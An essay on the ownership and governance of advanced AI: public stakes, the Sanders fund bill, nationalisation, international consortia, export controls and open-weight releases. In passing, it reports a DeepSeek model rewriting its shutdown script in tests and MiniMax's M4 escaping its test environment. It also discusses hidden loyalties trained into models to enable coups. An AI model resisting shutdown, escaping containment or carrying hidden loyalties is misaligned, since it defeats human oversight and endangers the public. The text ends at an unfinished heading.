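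But that clause protects the value of shares, not control of the company. A government that pays a fair price may take the system, leaving the shareholders with money but no say over what it does. Payment can also be slow. One of Bostrom's examples of a broken treaty is the seizure of the Black Hills from the Sioux in 1876–77. The Supreme Court upheld an award of about $100 million for that seizure under the constitutional protection for property, but only in 1980. The Sioux have refused the money because they want the land.

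Bostrom would therefore add practical obstacles to nationalisation. The developer could lobby against it and keep some of its weights and data centres abroad. Foreign countries could also hold keys to an off switch in its American data centres. For example, if nine countries each held a key and the machines ran only while at least four of them sent regular signals, at least six countries would have to stay silent to stop the machines.

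These measures conflict with keeping the system secure. Each foreign data centre gives thieves another place to steal the weights from, and a hostile government could target a switch that six friendly governments can use. The host could also refuse to allow the switch. If soldiers already occupied the building, they might have time to remove it.

A government can direct a company without owning it. Bostrom gives the example of US weapons makers such as Lockheed Martin. The government is their main customer, vets their staff, places officials in their factories, and can make them fill its orders first. It can also restrict foreign investors' votes and access to information. Bostrom rightly counts the government's power to block dangerous products as a strength of his model, but this degree of control gives foreign shareholders little assurance that their votes will still count when the stakes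 are highest.

He also suggests that foreign governments could sue a public benefit corporation that neglected its mission, though under Delaware's rule they would first have to own enough of its shares.

### The windfall clause

A company can share its gains without changing its owners. In 2020 the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, most of them at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a "windfall clause", in which a company makes a binding promise to give away part of any extreme profits. The company makes the promise early, when it costs little because such profits are unlikely. Since the company pays nothing until it has earned an enormous amount, the clause should hardly discourage investors.

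For example, a developer might promise 20 per cent of any annual profit above 1 per cent of world output. With output at about $120 trillion, the threshold is $1.2 trillion. If the developer earned $3 trillion in a year, it would owe

0.2 × ($3 trillion − $1.2 trillion) = $360 billion,

or about $44 for each person on Earth. That would make a large difference to the poorest billion people if they got all of it, but hardly any if everyone got an equal share.

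No leading developer appears to have adopted a windfall clause. The closest was OpenAI's old cap on returns, which limited the first investors to 100 times their investment and left anything above that to the nonprofit. OpenAI removed the cap in its 2025 reorganisation, which shows how weak such a promise is when the company that made it can renegotiate it. A clause would be safer in a contract with an outside charity that could sue and had no reason to agree to weaker terms.

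Anthropic has given away shares instead. Lichtenberg reports that it put 846.8 million of them, about 5 per cent of the company, into its own Public Benefit Fund. They were worth about $70 billion at the offering price. Each co-founder has also personally pledged to give away 80 per cent of their Anthropic shares. Unlike a windfall clause, a gift of shares has value before any extreme profits arrive, and it becomes more valuable if they do. The fund's Class N shares carry income but no ordinary votes.

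## Ownership by states or jointly by many states

A government that finds shareholders too weak and regulation too slow can become an owner itself. People use "public ownership" for at least four arrangements:

| Arrangement | What the public owns | Who decides what the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Passive stake | Shares in private companies, without a say | The companies' managers |
| Public model | A separate system, built with public money | The public body that builds it |
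| Nationalisation | The leading developers themselves | The government |
| Joint project | One developer, shared among several states | The member states, under whatever voting rule they agree |

An argument for one of these is often a poor argument for another. Americans could share in the profits without the government running a laboratory, and paying them a dividend would do little to address fears about what the companies might build.

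### The Sanders bill

US Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on 18 June 2026. Schena (2026) describes a sovereign wealth fund as a government-run fund that invests a state's surplus revenue. The Act's fund would start with shares taken from AI companies.

The bill would tax any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI computing equipment, large AI models or advanced robots. The company would pay in new shares until the fund held half of it. A company with 100 million shares would create another 100 million and give them to the fund. It would need no cash, but each existing shareholder's stake would halve. If it later issued shares to staff or investors, it would have to give the fund an equal number. A company with other businesses, such as Amazon with its shops, would have 90 days to split them from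 its AI business.

A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares and put as many directors on each board as the shares allowed. Those directors would have to promote workers' welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and the companies' solvency, and nobody could sue them for doing so at shareholders' expense. This duty goes well beyond the law on public benefit corporations, which lets directors put safety ahead of profit but doesn't require it.

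Because the fund would take half of every class of share, it would get half of the special shares through which Anthropic's founders and trust control that company. The founders could then no longer outvote everyone else. The fund would have exactly half of the ordinary votes, enough to block a proposal that needs a majority but not to pass one alone.

The president would choose the commissioners from lists drawn up by the leaders of the two houses of Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to the same party, and the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. These are reasonable safeguards, though if one party controlled both houses, its leaders would write all seven lists.

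Roll Call (2026) judged in June that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and Fortune (2026) reported that it had no official cosponsors. But a public stake has support on the right too. President Trump has proposed that the government take shares in AI companies, without specifying how many or what it would do with them. Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms* reports that Vice President Vance said Trump prefers "pre-distribution", or giving people a stake, to handing out cash.

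### What 69 per cent of Americans supported

In July newspapers and websites reported that 69 per cent of Americans wanted the public to own half of the big AI companies. The figure comes from Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), which questioned 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June. Verasight asked 849 of them whether they supported a proposal by "a Senator" to make AI companies "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public". Of these, 21 per cent supported it strongly and 48 per cent somewhat. The other 841 saw the same question with Bernie Sanders's name in it, and 64 per cent were in favour.

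The margin of error is 2.8 points for the whole sample, about 4 for half the sample and about 5.6 for the difference between the halves, so the five-point drop in support when Sanders was named could be chance. In Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), 82 per cent of Democrats, 77 per cent of independents and 59 per cent of Republicans supported the version without his name.

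The poll is good evidence that the idea isn't fringe, but weaker evidence that people want this bill. The question didn't mention a commission with votes and board seats, or that many people's pensions hold the shares whose value would be diluted. It also had no option for people who weren't sure. In the same survey, 56 per cent said they didn't know enough to have an opinion on whether the government or Anthropic was better placed to judge the safety of a disputed model.

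### What each resident would get

The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. The bill sets the annual payout at 5 per cent of the fund. With about 342 million residents, that makes

$7 trillion × 0.05 ÷ 342 million ≈ $1,023 each.

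Most of this would have to come from companies other than the famous developers. Anthropic ended its first day on the stock market, 19 November, worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, gives the latest price for OpenAI. Half of the two together is $1.5 trillion, so

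$1.5 trillion × 0.05 ÷ 342 million ≈ $219 each.

Adding half of the chipmaker Nvidia, which ABC News values at $3.6 trillion, raises the payment to about $482. To reach $7 trillion, the fund would need a half share of AI businesses worth $14 trillion in total. The rest would have to come from the AI divisions of companies like Microsoft, Google and SpaceX, and nobody knows what those divisions would sell for on their own. Investors might also pay less for any AI company once a commission with goals other than profit held half its votes.

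It isn't clear where the cash would come from either. A fund made up of shares can make payments only if the companies pay dividends or the fund sells some of its holdings, and fast-growing companies seldom pay dividends. Under the bill, payments need not involve selling shares, but it doesn't name another source large enough to replace the sales. If the fund sold a twentieth of its shares every year, its stake would fall from 50 per cent to about 30 per cent in ten years. It would lose votes at the same rate, so funding payments this way would weaken its power to block decisions.

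Congress would also have to appropriate the money each year, and could spend it on health care, schools or housing instead of sending people cheques.

Even if all this worked and each resident got $1,023, the size of the payment wouldn't show whether the public had gained any influence over what Anthropic builds. It would be the same whether the commission voted the shares, the president voted them, or the law left them with no votes. The plan also excludes people abroad, so a translator in Peru who lost her work to an American model would get neither a payment nor a vote.

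### Keeping the stake passive

OpenAI has proposed its own public fund, which companies would join voluntarily. Fortune (2026), reporting on the various plans for a public stake, gives industry estimates of 1 to 5 per cent of the shares. At the November price, 5 per cent of OpenAI is worth $62.5 billion, and an annual payout of 5 per cent of that would be about $9 for each American.

Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, also recommends a small stake without votes. He would put the shares in a separate fund, out of reach of any ministry that regulates or buys AI. The law would cap or suspend the shares' voting rights, and any directors the fund appointed would be independent and have a narrow financial task. The government would promise no rescue if the company failed and no relief from competition law, liability or safety rules.

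His main reason is that a state which owns part of a company may regulate it less strictly. If a new safety rule cut Anthropic's value by a tenth, or $175 billion, a government that owned half the company would lose $87.5 billion, while one that owned 5 per cent would lose $8.75 billion. Keeping the stake in a separate fund would help, but politicians will still notice if a regulation shrinks the fund's payments to their voters. Kalash also warns that giving up a few per cent could be cheap political insurance for a developer that might otherwise face a break-up.

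A passive stake is a fairly good answer to people who think the public deserves a share of the income, whether because taxpayers funded the early research or because everyone's writing went into the models. But it doesn't address the argument from democracy, that nobody should have as much power as the owner of a strong machine intelligence might. Sanders's commission would at least address that argument, but it would also give political appointees half the votes in every large AI company in the country. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate the conduct of competing companies, but seven commissioners with board members at all of those companies would find it hard to avoid coordinating them.

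### A public model beside the private ones

In *Build AI by the People, for the People* (2023), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders propose leaving the companies alone and creating an "AI public option" alongside them. The term comes from American health policy, where a public option is a government insurance plan that competes with private ones. A public agency would build capable models under political oversight and let anyone use them or develop products from them.

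They expect a public model to give everyone access to a decent model, whatever the companies charged. They also expect it to set a standard that private models would have to beat, for instance in openness about training data. A company that slipped advertising into its model's answers would risk losing customers to a service that didn't.

Switzerland has built such a model. In September 2025 the federal universities in Zurich and Lausanne and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, in versions with 8 and 70 billion weights. They trained it on about 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, and published the weights, the code and a full account of the data. A Swiss hospital or ministry can run Apertus on its own machines. It can also check what went into the model, which it can't do with Claude or even Kimi K3.

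But Apertus was well behind the frontier. On general tests, the larger version did about as well as a Llama model of the same size that Meta had released more than a year earlier. Kimi K3 has 40 times as many weights as either. A rich country could afford to do better. If a leading model costs $2 billion to develop, that is less than $6 for each American. But the government would have to spend that again, and probably more, on every new generation, and compete for engineers with companies that can pay them in shares.

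A public model could come with commitments that today's free open-weight models lack. Strong open-weight models already hold down prices and guarantee access, but they exist only as long as companies like Moonshot AI choose to publish them, and Moonshot AI has not identified its training data. A public developer's founding law could require it to keep publishing its models and to identify their training data. The developer might also be tempted to shape its models' answers, and Kalash's warning that the state shouldn't decide what AI may say applies more strongly to a model the state has trained itself. People who distrusted the public model could use a competitor's, which is the main advantage of this arrangement over nationalisation.

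A public option leaves companies in control of their most capable systems. A Swiss public model with last year's capabilities would not address the worry that one developer's unreleased model could design a weapon or outmanoeuvre a legislature.

### Taking the companies over

Because of that worry, some people want the state to own the leading developers outright. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that can't be left to oligarchs. He points to a senior Anthropic researcher who puts the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent and still works there. He adds that outsiders can't see inside the laboratories, so they can't tell whether the people there are building an extinction machine or exaggerating to attract investors.

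Anthropic's draft bill would let regulators block a model's release if it risked more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. Ackerman's sharpest charge is that this gives permission to kill up to 50 people, which is unfair because a threshold for one government power doesn't make smaller harms legal. Similarly, a rule that grounds an aircraft type after a crash doesn't permit airlines to injure passengers. Someone could still reasonably think the threshold is too high.

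Ackerman's argument about secrecy and incentives is stronger. If a company gets the profits and everyone shares the danger, it will accept more danger than the public would. But that is also an argument for inspectors and for a power to halt releases, which 81 per cent of Verasight's respondents supported. A state laboratory might be harder to scrutinise than a private one, because governments can classify their work.

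Taimur Baig, chief economist of the Singaporean bank DBS, and Anthony Annett, formerly of the International Monetary Fund, made a more measured case in May 2026. Khanna (2026), in *Who should own AI?*, sets it out before disagreeing with it. It has three strands:

1. Advanced AI, like nuclear technology, can serve both peaceful and catastrophic ends, and states keep nuclear technology under their control.
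2. A few companies are building systems on which whole economies may depend, and they could turn that wealth into political power.
3. Public money paid for decades of the research, and the public produced the data, so the public deserves a share of the proceeds.

A dividend would be enough to satisfy the third argument, without state ownership. The second is an argument for preventing concentrated power, and moving all of that power to the government is an odd way to do so. The case for state ownership therefore depends mostly on the first.

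Khanna replies that the nuclear comparison fails. Uranium is physical, he argues, and inspectors can guard an enrichment plant, whereas AI is code and know-how that have already spread across borders, partly through freely downloadable Chinese models. He is right about models already released. But the next leading model starts out as one file in a few guarded buildings, and training it takes an enormous number of chips. Chips are physical, scarce and made by very few companies, so in that respect AI looks more like uranium than Khanna allows.

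His reply works better as a point about foreign rivals. If the United States nationalised its leading developers now, it would own models perhaps four to seven months ahead of the best open-weight ones, but it would not own general AI. It would need other countries' agreement to control general AI as states control nuclear weapons, and a treaty on chips could work just as well if the companies stayed private.

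He also thinks that state laboratories would develop AI more slowly and make it safer but less capable, because bureaucracies reward caution. Ackerman could accept that, since someone who believes the technology may kill everybody will count a slower pace as a benefit, as long as less cautious developers elsewhere don't take the lead.

Khanna usefully distinguishes between the parts of the industry that a state might nationalise. The case is strongest for the few models that could help cause a catastrophe. It is weaker for chips and data centres, where he thinks export controls and testing standards would be enough, and weakest for the thousands of companies that build products on other people's models. A country like Singapore, which has only companies of this last kind, would frighten off investors and gain no safety by nationalising them.

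Adam Thierer rejects all such proposals in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026). He distinguishes "hard" nationalisation, or outright ownership, from a "soft" kind that includes equity stakes and profit-sharing. In his view, both replace competition with politics. He argues that competition among many firms shows which ideas work, whereas a government that owns part of an industry has to pick which firms and technical approaches to support. He would address the risks through general regulation and broad-based taxes.

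This is a strong objection to merging the leading developers into one state enterprise. The lead has changed hands since 2023 because several companies were making different bets, and a single director could have backed the wrong one. The objection is much weaker against a 5 per cent holding without votes, whose managers would not choose which bets to back. Thierer's "soft" category includes both that holding and a commission that votes half the shares, although the two would affect competition very differently.

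The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has long argued that no single company or government should control general AI, and he would rather spread it over a decentralised network. In his view, nationalisation would only change which single party controls it.

The government would also have to compensate the shareholders, and Anthropic and OpenAI are together worth $3 trillion, or nearly $8,800 for each American. Sanders's bill avoids paying by calling the transfer a tax. Shareholders would surely ask the courts whether a tax of half of a company, paid in shares, is really a taking that requires compensation.

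### Seizing power with a single system

A ruler who wants to overthrow a constitution has always needed other people's help. Soldiers have to occupy the parliament, police arrest the opposition, and officials keep collecting taxes, and any of them can refuse. In August 1991, the leaders of a coup in Moscow nominally had the army, the KGB and the interior ministry on their side, but special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

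*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. Once AI systems can do the work of soldiers, hackers and civil servants, a small group needs only the systems' obedience. Copies of one model will tend to make the same choice, whereas some human officers might refuse an order that others would follow. The report also warns that someone could train a hidden loyalty into a system, so that it would serve the public faithfully until the person it was secretly loyal to ordered otherwise.

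Nationalisation would make it easier for leaders to use the system against their opponents. It would put the most capable system under the same chain of command as the army and the police. It would probably leave no independent developer with a model good enough to search the state's system for hidden loyalties or to help the opposition defend itself. Official secrecy would also let the people in charge limit who knew what the system was doing. At present, a company could refuse a president who wanted a model to draw up lists of opponents, and he would have to approach another, but if the state ran the only laboratory, he would only need to replace its director.

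The chief executive of a private company could also plant a hidden loyalty, and voters can't remove him. Courts, legislators and elections can restrain a government, at least at first. Whether state or private ownership is more dangerous depends a great deal on the country. Nationalisation would worry people less in Norway than in a state whose ruler already controls the judges.

A state could reduce the danger by dividing control. It could require several branches of government to approve any change to the model's instructions, give the opposition in the legislature access to equally capable systems, and have outside auditors examine the model's training. But the government bound by these rules also has the power to suspend them.

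### CERN and Intelsat

Several governments could own a system together, so that none could misuse it without the others' consent. Proponents often call for a "CERN for AI". CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics near Geneva, was founded in 1954. Its members pay roughly in proportion to their national income, but each has one vote on its council. Germany pays about a fifth of the budget and has about 4 per cent of the votes. CERN's convention forbids military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results.

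Those rules suit a project on AI safety or a larger Apertus, but they would work badly for a joint monopoly on strong machine intelligence, because a laboratory that publishes everything cannot keep its results exclusive to its members for long. It would also be hard to persuade the United States to accept one vote per country, since it has most of the world's AI computing power and would be giving up a lead for one vote among dozens.

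Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought prefer Intelsat as a precedent. In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), they point out that general AI, unlike particle physics or the atomic bomb, will have mainly commercial uses. Intelsat was also a commercial project. It began in 1964 to build and own the first worldwide system of communications satellites, and its members divided costs, income and votes by formula.

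Under the interim agreement, a member's votes equalled its share of the investment. The American member, a private company called Comsat that Congress had created for the purpose, started with 61 per cent. An important decision needed the votes of the largest member and at least 12.5 points more:

61 + 12.5 = 73.5 per cent.

Comsat therefore had to find some partners, but its partners had only 39 per cent between them and could decide nothing without it. Countries that joined later could take up to 17 per cent in all, which came proportionally out of everyone's share. That left the Americans with at least

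61 × 0.83 ≈ 50.6 per cent.

A permanent agreement replaced these rules in 1973. It based each member's share on its use of the satellites, with a minimum of 0.05 per cent, and capped any one governor's votes at 40 per cent. If the board couldn't agree unanimously, a major decision needed either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, whatever their shares. A member with 40 per cent could block the first route, since the others had only 60, but it could lose on the second if no more than two other governors sided with it. A separate assembly, in which every state had one vote, considered general policy.

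MacAskill and Hadshar take Intelsat as proof that countries can jointly build a technology of commercial and strategic importance, and that both the United States and its allies gained more than they would have if the United States had acted alone. The equivalent for AI would be a developer led by the United States and partly owned by its partners, with votes in proportion to investment. The partners would get income, access and some power to block decisions. The United States would get money, a more secure supply of chips and tools from Taiwan and the Netherlands, and fewer rival projects. Unlike open global investment, which sells shares to anyone who can pay, this developer would sell shares to governments or to companies that governments chose.

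The most attractive feature of the precedent is that the leading country didn't have to give up control at the start. The United States accepted a smaller share later, when the system was working and other countries were using more of it. The formula could also let poorer countries join cheaply, since the minimum share of a $10 billion project would cost $5 million.

Unlike a satellite, an AI system can be copied, so a country that has had a copy of the weights could keep using the system after leaving the consortium. To prevent this, the members would have to keep the weights where none could use them alone, but involving more governments in guarding them would give spies more chances to steal them. The United States might also stop sharing once the technology looked decisive, as it did with Britain over atomic energy in 1946.

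The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and helped set up a rival network. This did the West little harm, because two telephone systems can exist side by side. A joint American and allied AI project without China might reduce the race to two large competitors, but it might also convince China that it was facing a military alliance. Tying votes to use, as Intelsat did, is fair for telephone calls, but with general AI it would give the most power to whoever already depended on it most.

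A joint project still looks better than a national one as protection against a seizure of power. If major changes to the system required two-thirds of the votes and no country had more than 40 per cent, a president who wanted to use it against his own citizens would need foreign governments to agree. That protection would be weaker if all the data centres were in his country.

### Control without title

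A government can stop a model's owner from using it without holding any shares, though most of the debate about ownership is over who should hold them. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. Such steps have grown into a system of government control that Lawfare described as licensing in practice.

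Anthropic still owned the two models throughout. It kept the weights on its machines and whatever claims it had against thieves and competitors. But for 19 days it lost the ownership rights that matter most to a company, the right to manage the models and the right to earn income from selling access to them. Sanders's fund, with half the votes, could not have done as much so quickly, because its directors would first have had to persuade a board.

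States can also control developers through their suppliers. Since 2019, under American pressure, the Dutch government has withheld the export licence ASML needs to sell its most advanced chip-printing machines to China. The government does not own ASML, but its decision has affected every Chinese developer. If any government could impose a lasting monopoly on general AI, it would more likely do so by restricting supplies than by buying laboratories.

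This kind of control works much better for stopping a model than for getting one built. The Commerce Department could take a model off the market, but it could not use export controls to make Anthropic train a safer one. Control also depends on how far the state's legal authority extends, so no American order could have withdrawn Kimi K3 once people in other countries had downloaded the weights.

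Export controls are also less transparent than ownership would be. Sanders's commission would have to publish, at least quarterly, every vote it cast. A department that withdraws a model under export controls has no comparable duty to explain itself to the public, and a government that can switch off the leading models this way has little need to own them.

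## Publishing the weights so that nobody can exclude others

Some developers deliberately publish their models' weights so that no government can withdraw them, and this implies a position on who should own AI. Publishing the weights comes closer than any other arrangement in use to leaving a model without an owner. The developer gives up the right to exclude others, and nobody else acquires it, because anyone who downloads the model may run it but can't stop others from running it.

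### What the developer gives up and keeps

DeepSeek releases its weights mainly under the MIT licence, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Anyone may use, alter and sell such a model as long as they pass on the licence text. The licence frees everyone from any duty they had not to copy the file. DeepSeek also loses practical control that no licence could preserve, as 刘 (2026) points out in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. It can't close a fraudster's account, repair a fault in every copy or withdraw the release.

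The developer keeps its training data, its unpublished methods, its chips, its name and its next model. It can also sell access to the model it gave away, though this pays badly. Mozilla estimates that open models account for about a third of real-world use but only 4 per cent of revenue. For the same amount of use, closed models therefore earn about

(96 ÷ 67) ÷ (4 ÷ 33) ≈ 12

times as much.

Publishing the weights can still be good business. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Once the weights were out, other companies could serve the model on their own machines and spread it much further than Moonshot AI could have alone.

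People who download a model take on some of an owner's burdens. The law firm Cooley warns in *Unlocking the Weights* that a company running a model itself has to secure it and monitor its use, and may have no supplier to compensate it if the model's answers infringe someone's copyright.

### Licence conditions that can still bite

Many open-weight licences are more restrictive than DeepSeek's. Cooley describes commercial limits, forbidden uses, volume restrictions and bans on using a model or its answers to train a competitor. Some licences contain a "copyleft" clause, under which anyone who distributes an altered version must publish it on the same terms. *The Open-Weight AI War* (2026) gives Meta's conditions for Llama 4, and *开源“围剿”闭源，中国大模型掀翻硅谷定价逻辑* (吕, 2026) describes the payments Moonshot AI can ask for.

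If weights have no copyright, license terms may bind only the people who accepted them. The terms matter most where the developer can detect a breach and the user has something to lose.

| Condition | Example | Whom it can still affect |
|---|---|---|
| Payment by large hosts | Up to 30 per cent of revenue for Kimi K3, negotiated case by case | Hosts that advertise the model and want good relations with its developer |
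| Size threshold | Separate permission for Llama 4 above 700 million monthly users | A few giant companies, all easy to identify |
| Naming | "Built with Llama" on products, and "Llama" at the start of derived models' names | Anyone with a public product |
| Forbidden uses | No fraud or harassment | Established businesses, but hardly any criminals |
| No training of competitors | No use of the answers to improve a rival model | Companies whose staff might report it, since training happens in private |
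| Copyleft | Altered versions stay open | Companies that distribute their version openly |

Careful companies will often obey terms that a court might not enforce. Cooley tells its clients to read the licence before they deploy a model, and few of them would want a dispute over the licence during a merger. Meta's size threshold is therefore useful to Meta, because it lets almost everyone use Llama 4 while keeping the right to exclude the few companies big enough to threaten Meta's business.

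### Weights without the recipe

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, calls an AI system open source only if its developer shares the training code and detailed information about the data as well as the weights. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information about the data that this definition requires. Switzerland's Apertus model does include it.

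In *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, the Open Source Initiative argues that weights alone don't let people use, study, share and modify a system. That is too strong, since people use, share and modify Kimi K3 every day, but they can't study it properly without the training data. They can't easily check whether the developer trained it on pirated books or on questions from a public test, and they are less likely to find a loyalty that someone planted during training. They also have to wait for the developer to make the next version.

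### Many users and no single master

In August 2026 Meta resumed publishing weights after a period of keeping them closed. 吕 reports that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a letter dividing AI companies into those that concentrate superintelligence in a few laboratories and those that distribute it widely. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, already thought people were right to fear concentrating the power to create general AI, though she noted that safety researchers disagreed about openness.

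If many people can run a strong model, no company or president can decide alone what it does or who gets to use it. In June, Anthropic's customers lost access to two of its models for 19 days. A hospital running a downloaded model on its own machines would not have lost access. Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) adds that such models give poorer countries affordable access. Chinese models made up 41 per cent of a year's downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, although that figure doesn't show how many went to poor countries.

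Releasing the weights also limits what the developer can charge. When DeepSeek raised the peak price of its V4-Pro model's output from 6 to 27 yuan per million tokens in August, customers could look for another company hosting the same weights. Anthropic's customers can't do that, because only companies Anthropic has approved can sell access to Claude.

Outsiders can also test a published model more thoroughly. In November the research organisation Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 per cent of tests without the provider's filters, and in 12 per cent with them. Someone with access only through DeepSeek's service would have seen the lower figure.

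Some of the most vocal supporters of release have a stake in it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted an open letter in July urging Washington not to restrict open weights too early, and his company sells the chips people need to run them. Meta supported release while its closed competitors were ahead of it. These interests don't make the companies' arguments wrong, but they suggest that the companies may support release only while it is profitable.

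### What a developer can't take back

Concordia's result also supports the case against release. A developer's filters stay on its servers when it publishes the weights, so every downloader gets the unfiltered version, which resisted shutdown in 40 per cent of tests. A downloader can also retrain a model to comply with dangerous requests that its developer trained it to refuse.

Once a model's weights are published, a mistake is permanent. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports that the Chinese developer MiniMax tested its new M4 model and found that it could break modern encryption schemes with no publicly known weakness. M4 could also combine software flaws to escape its test environment and attack MiniMax's own systems. MiniMax restricted some of these abilities in the public version and plans to offer them only to a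 few Chinese research institutions.

DeepSeek replies that defenders also benefit, because they can run a published model on their own machines and use it to find flaws before attackers do. This argument works well for a browser that updates itself overnight, but poorly for a hospital scanner that nobody has updated in ten years, and even worse for a biological weapon.

Releasing the weights also helps rivals, including hostile governments and careless developers. Krywko quotes Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, who thinks a world dominated by open-weight models could be "a dystopian hellscape". Like Huang, Ball has an obvious interest in the matter, since OpenAI would lose a great deal of money in such a world.

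A government could try to restrict open-weight models. Open Source Initiative's *Why Openness Matters More Than Ever* (2026) describes the US government considering trade block-lists and executive orders in August. According to Mozilla, the government debated a ban and decided against it. A ban might have kept American cloud companies from hosting Chinese models, but people who had already downloaded the models would still have had the files.

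### Bostrom's predictions

Bostrom examined these questions in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), before anyone had published a strong language model. He used "openness" mainly to mean releasing source code and publishing algorithms promptly. His predictions apply only roughly to releasing weights, because that hands over the finished product even if the methods stay secret.

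He expected openness to tighten the race. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in compute and data, and more of them will be near the front. The race is tight, with open-weight models a few months behind the leading models. But the leading American developers became more secretive after 2017, so openness can't be the whole explanation. Distillation, rediscovery and engineers changing jobs must also contribute.

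Bostrom argued that a tight race makes it hard to pause. If a finished system needs six more months of safety work, a team that does the work may lose its lead to one that skips it. So far, leaders have paused more than this suggests. 刘 reports that OpenAI suspended some internal training to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model from November to January. But that two-month delay is shorter than most estimates of how far followers lag behind, and nobody has yet tried a pause long enough to give up the lead.

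Bostrom also doubted that a large number of AI systems would keep one another in check, because systems built from the same template may share the same flaw. If a thousand separately managed companies run Kimi K3, they all use the same weights. If the model has a dangerous behavior that appears only in rare circumstances, every copy probably has it.

His point about commitment has held up best. He argued that a developer that can stop publishing whenever it likes has made no credible promise to share. His example of openness was the newly founded OpenAI, which Elon Musk had defended in 2015 by saying that the best protection against misuse was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI". OpenAI now keeps its leading models closed.

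Bostrom thought that, on balance, openness about code and science would probably increase the long-term danger, even though it would make a monopoly less likely. He was much keener on openness about safety methods and a developer's goals. A company can be open about both without publishing any weights.

### The same file and different numbers of copies

Bostrom also predicted that free algorithms would make compute more important, and so favour those who were already rich and powerful. This is the main problem with the claim that open weights end concentration, because even when everyone can have the weights, the people with the most chips can run the most copies.

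Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 accelerators for Kimi K3. Suppose a university has 64 and a cloud company has 64,000. Both want to solve a problem on which each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, and the university can make ten attempts a day. The company can make 10,000. Their chances of solving it that day are

university: 1 − 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 1 per cent

company: 1 − 0.999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.995 per cent.

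If each attempt had a 50 per cent chance instead, the university would succeed 99.9 per cent of the time and the company's extra machines would hardly matter. Open weights therefore nearly equalise power over routine work, but not over the hardest problems, such as finding a new drug or a way into a well-defended network. The company's advantage is somewhat smaller than calculated, because copies of one model tend to fail in the same way.

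Many people can't run the best open-weight model. On the index Mozilla uses, the best model that fits on one server scores ten points below the top, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip scores 23 below. When Mozilla asked 1,411 developers about the obstacles to using open models, they named the cost of infrastructure and compute most often.

Even the developers of open-weight models are short of machines. MiniMax says that it ran into power limits on several kinds of chip during most stages of M4's development. Most of the computing power installed since 2022 is in the United States, so when a Chinese company publishes a model's weights, American companies may be able to run more copies of the model than it can. The American companies can also use the same chips to run better models of their own and keep the weights of those models private.

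OpenUK's *The Commons we have not yet created* (2026) accepts that openness without public compute mostly benefits private companies. It proposes a copyleft licence under which companies that sell access to a model pay a share back to the commons that produced it. A cooperative of users would govern the system and spend the income on training the next one. The proposal addresses the right problem, but the payments would depend on a licence that may be unenforceable, and somebody would have to buy the first chips. OpenUK says nobody has yet done all of this at full scale.

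### Goertzel's decentralised network

Ben Goertzel wants to spread control over the machines and the decisions as well as the weights. In 2017 he founded SingularityNET, a marketplace where developers offer AI services and algorithms and no central authority decides who may take part. *Ben Goertzel Critiques Government Control of AI Companies* (Miller, 2026) reports that SingularityNET formed the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance with Fetch.ai, Ocean Protocol and others in 2024. People use the alliance's digital token, FET, to pay for services and take part in governance.

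Token holders would therefore make the decisions, and anyone can buy tokens. In most such schemes, people with more tokens get more votes, so the network is more like a company with worldwide shareholders than a democracy. A translator in Peru with no savings to buy tokens would have no more say than she has at Anthropic. Few holders usually vote. If the owners of a tenth of the tokens take part, someone with just over 5 per cent of the total can decide the result alone.

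So far Goertzel's project has produced a marketplace, an alliance and a token, but no model that competes with Kimi K3. Ocean Protocol left the alliance in October 2025. Training a large model on a decentralised network is also technically harder, because the chips have to exchange results constantly, and machines scattered around the world do this much more slowly than machines in one building. Such a network can more easily run models that someone else has trained, but then it depends on companies continuing to publish them. If the network did produce a strong machine intelligence, the lack of a central authority would make it hard for anyone to switch the system off.

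### Whether the strongest models are still public

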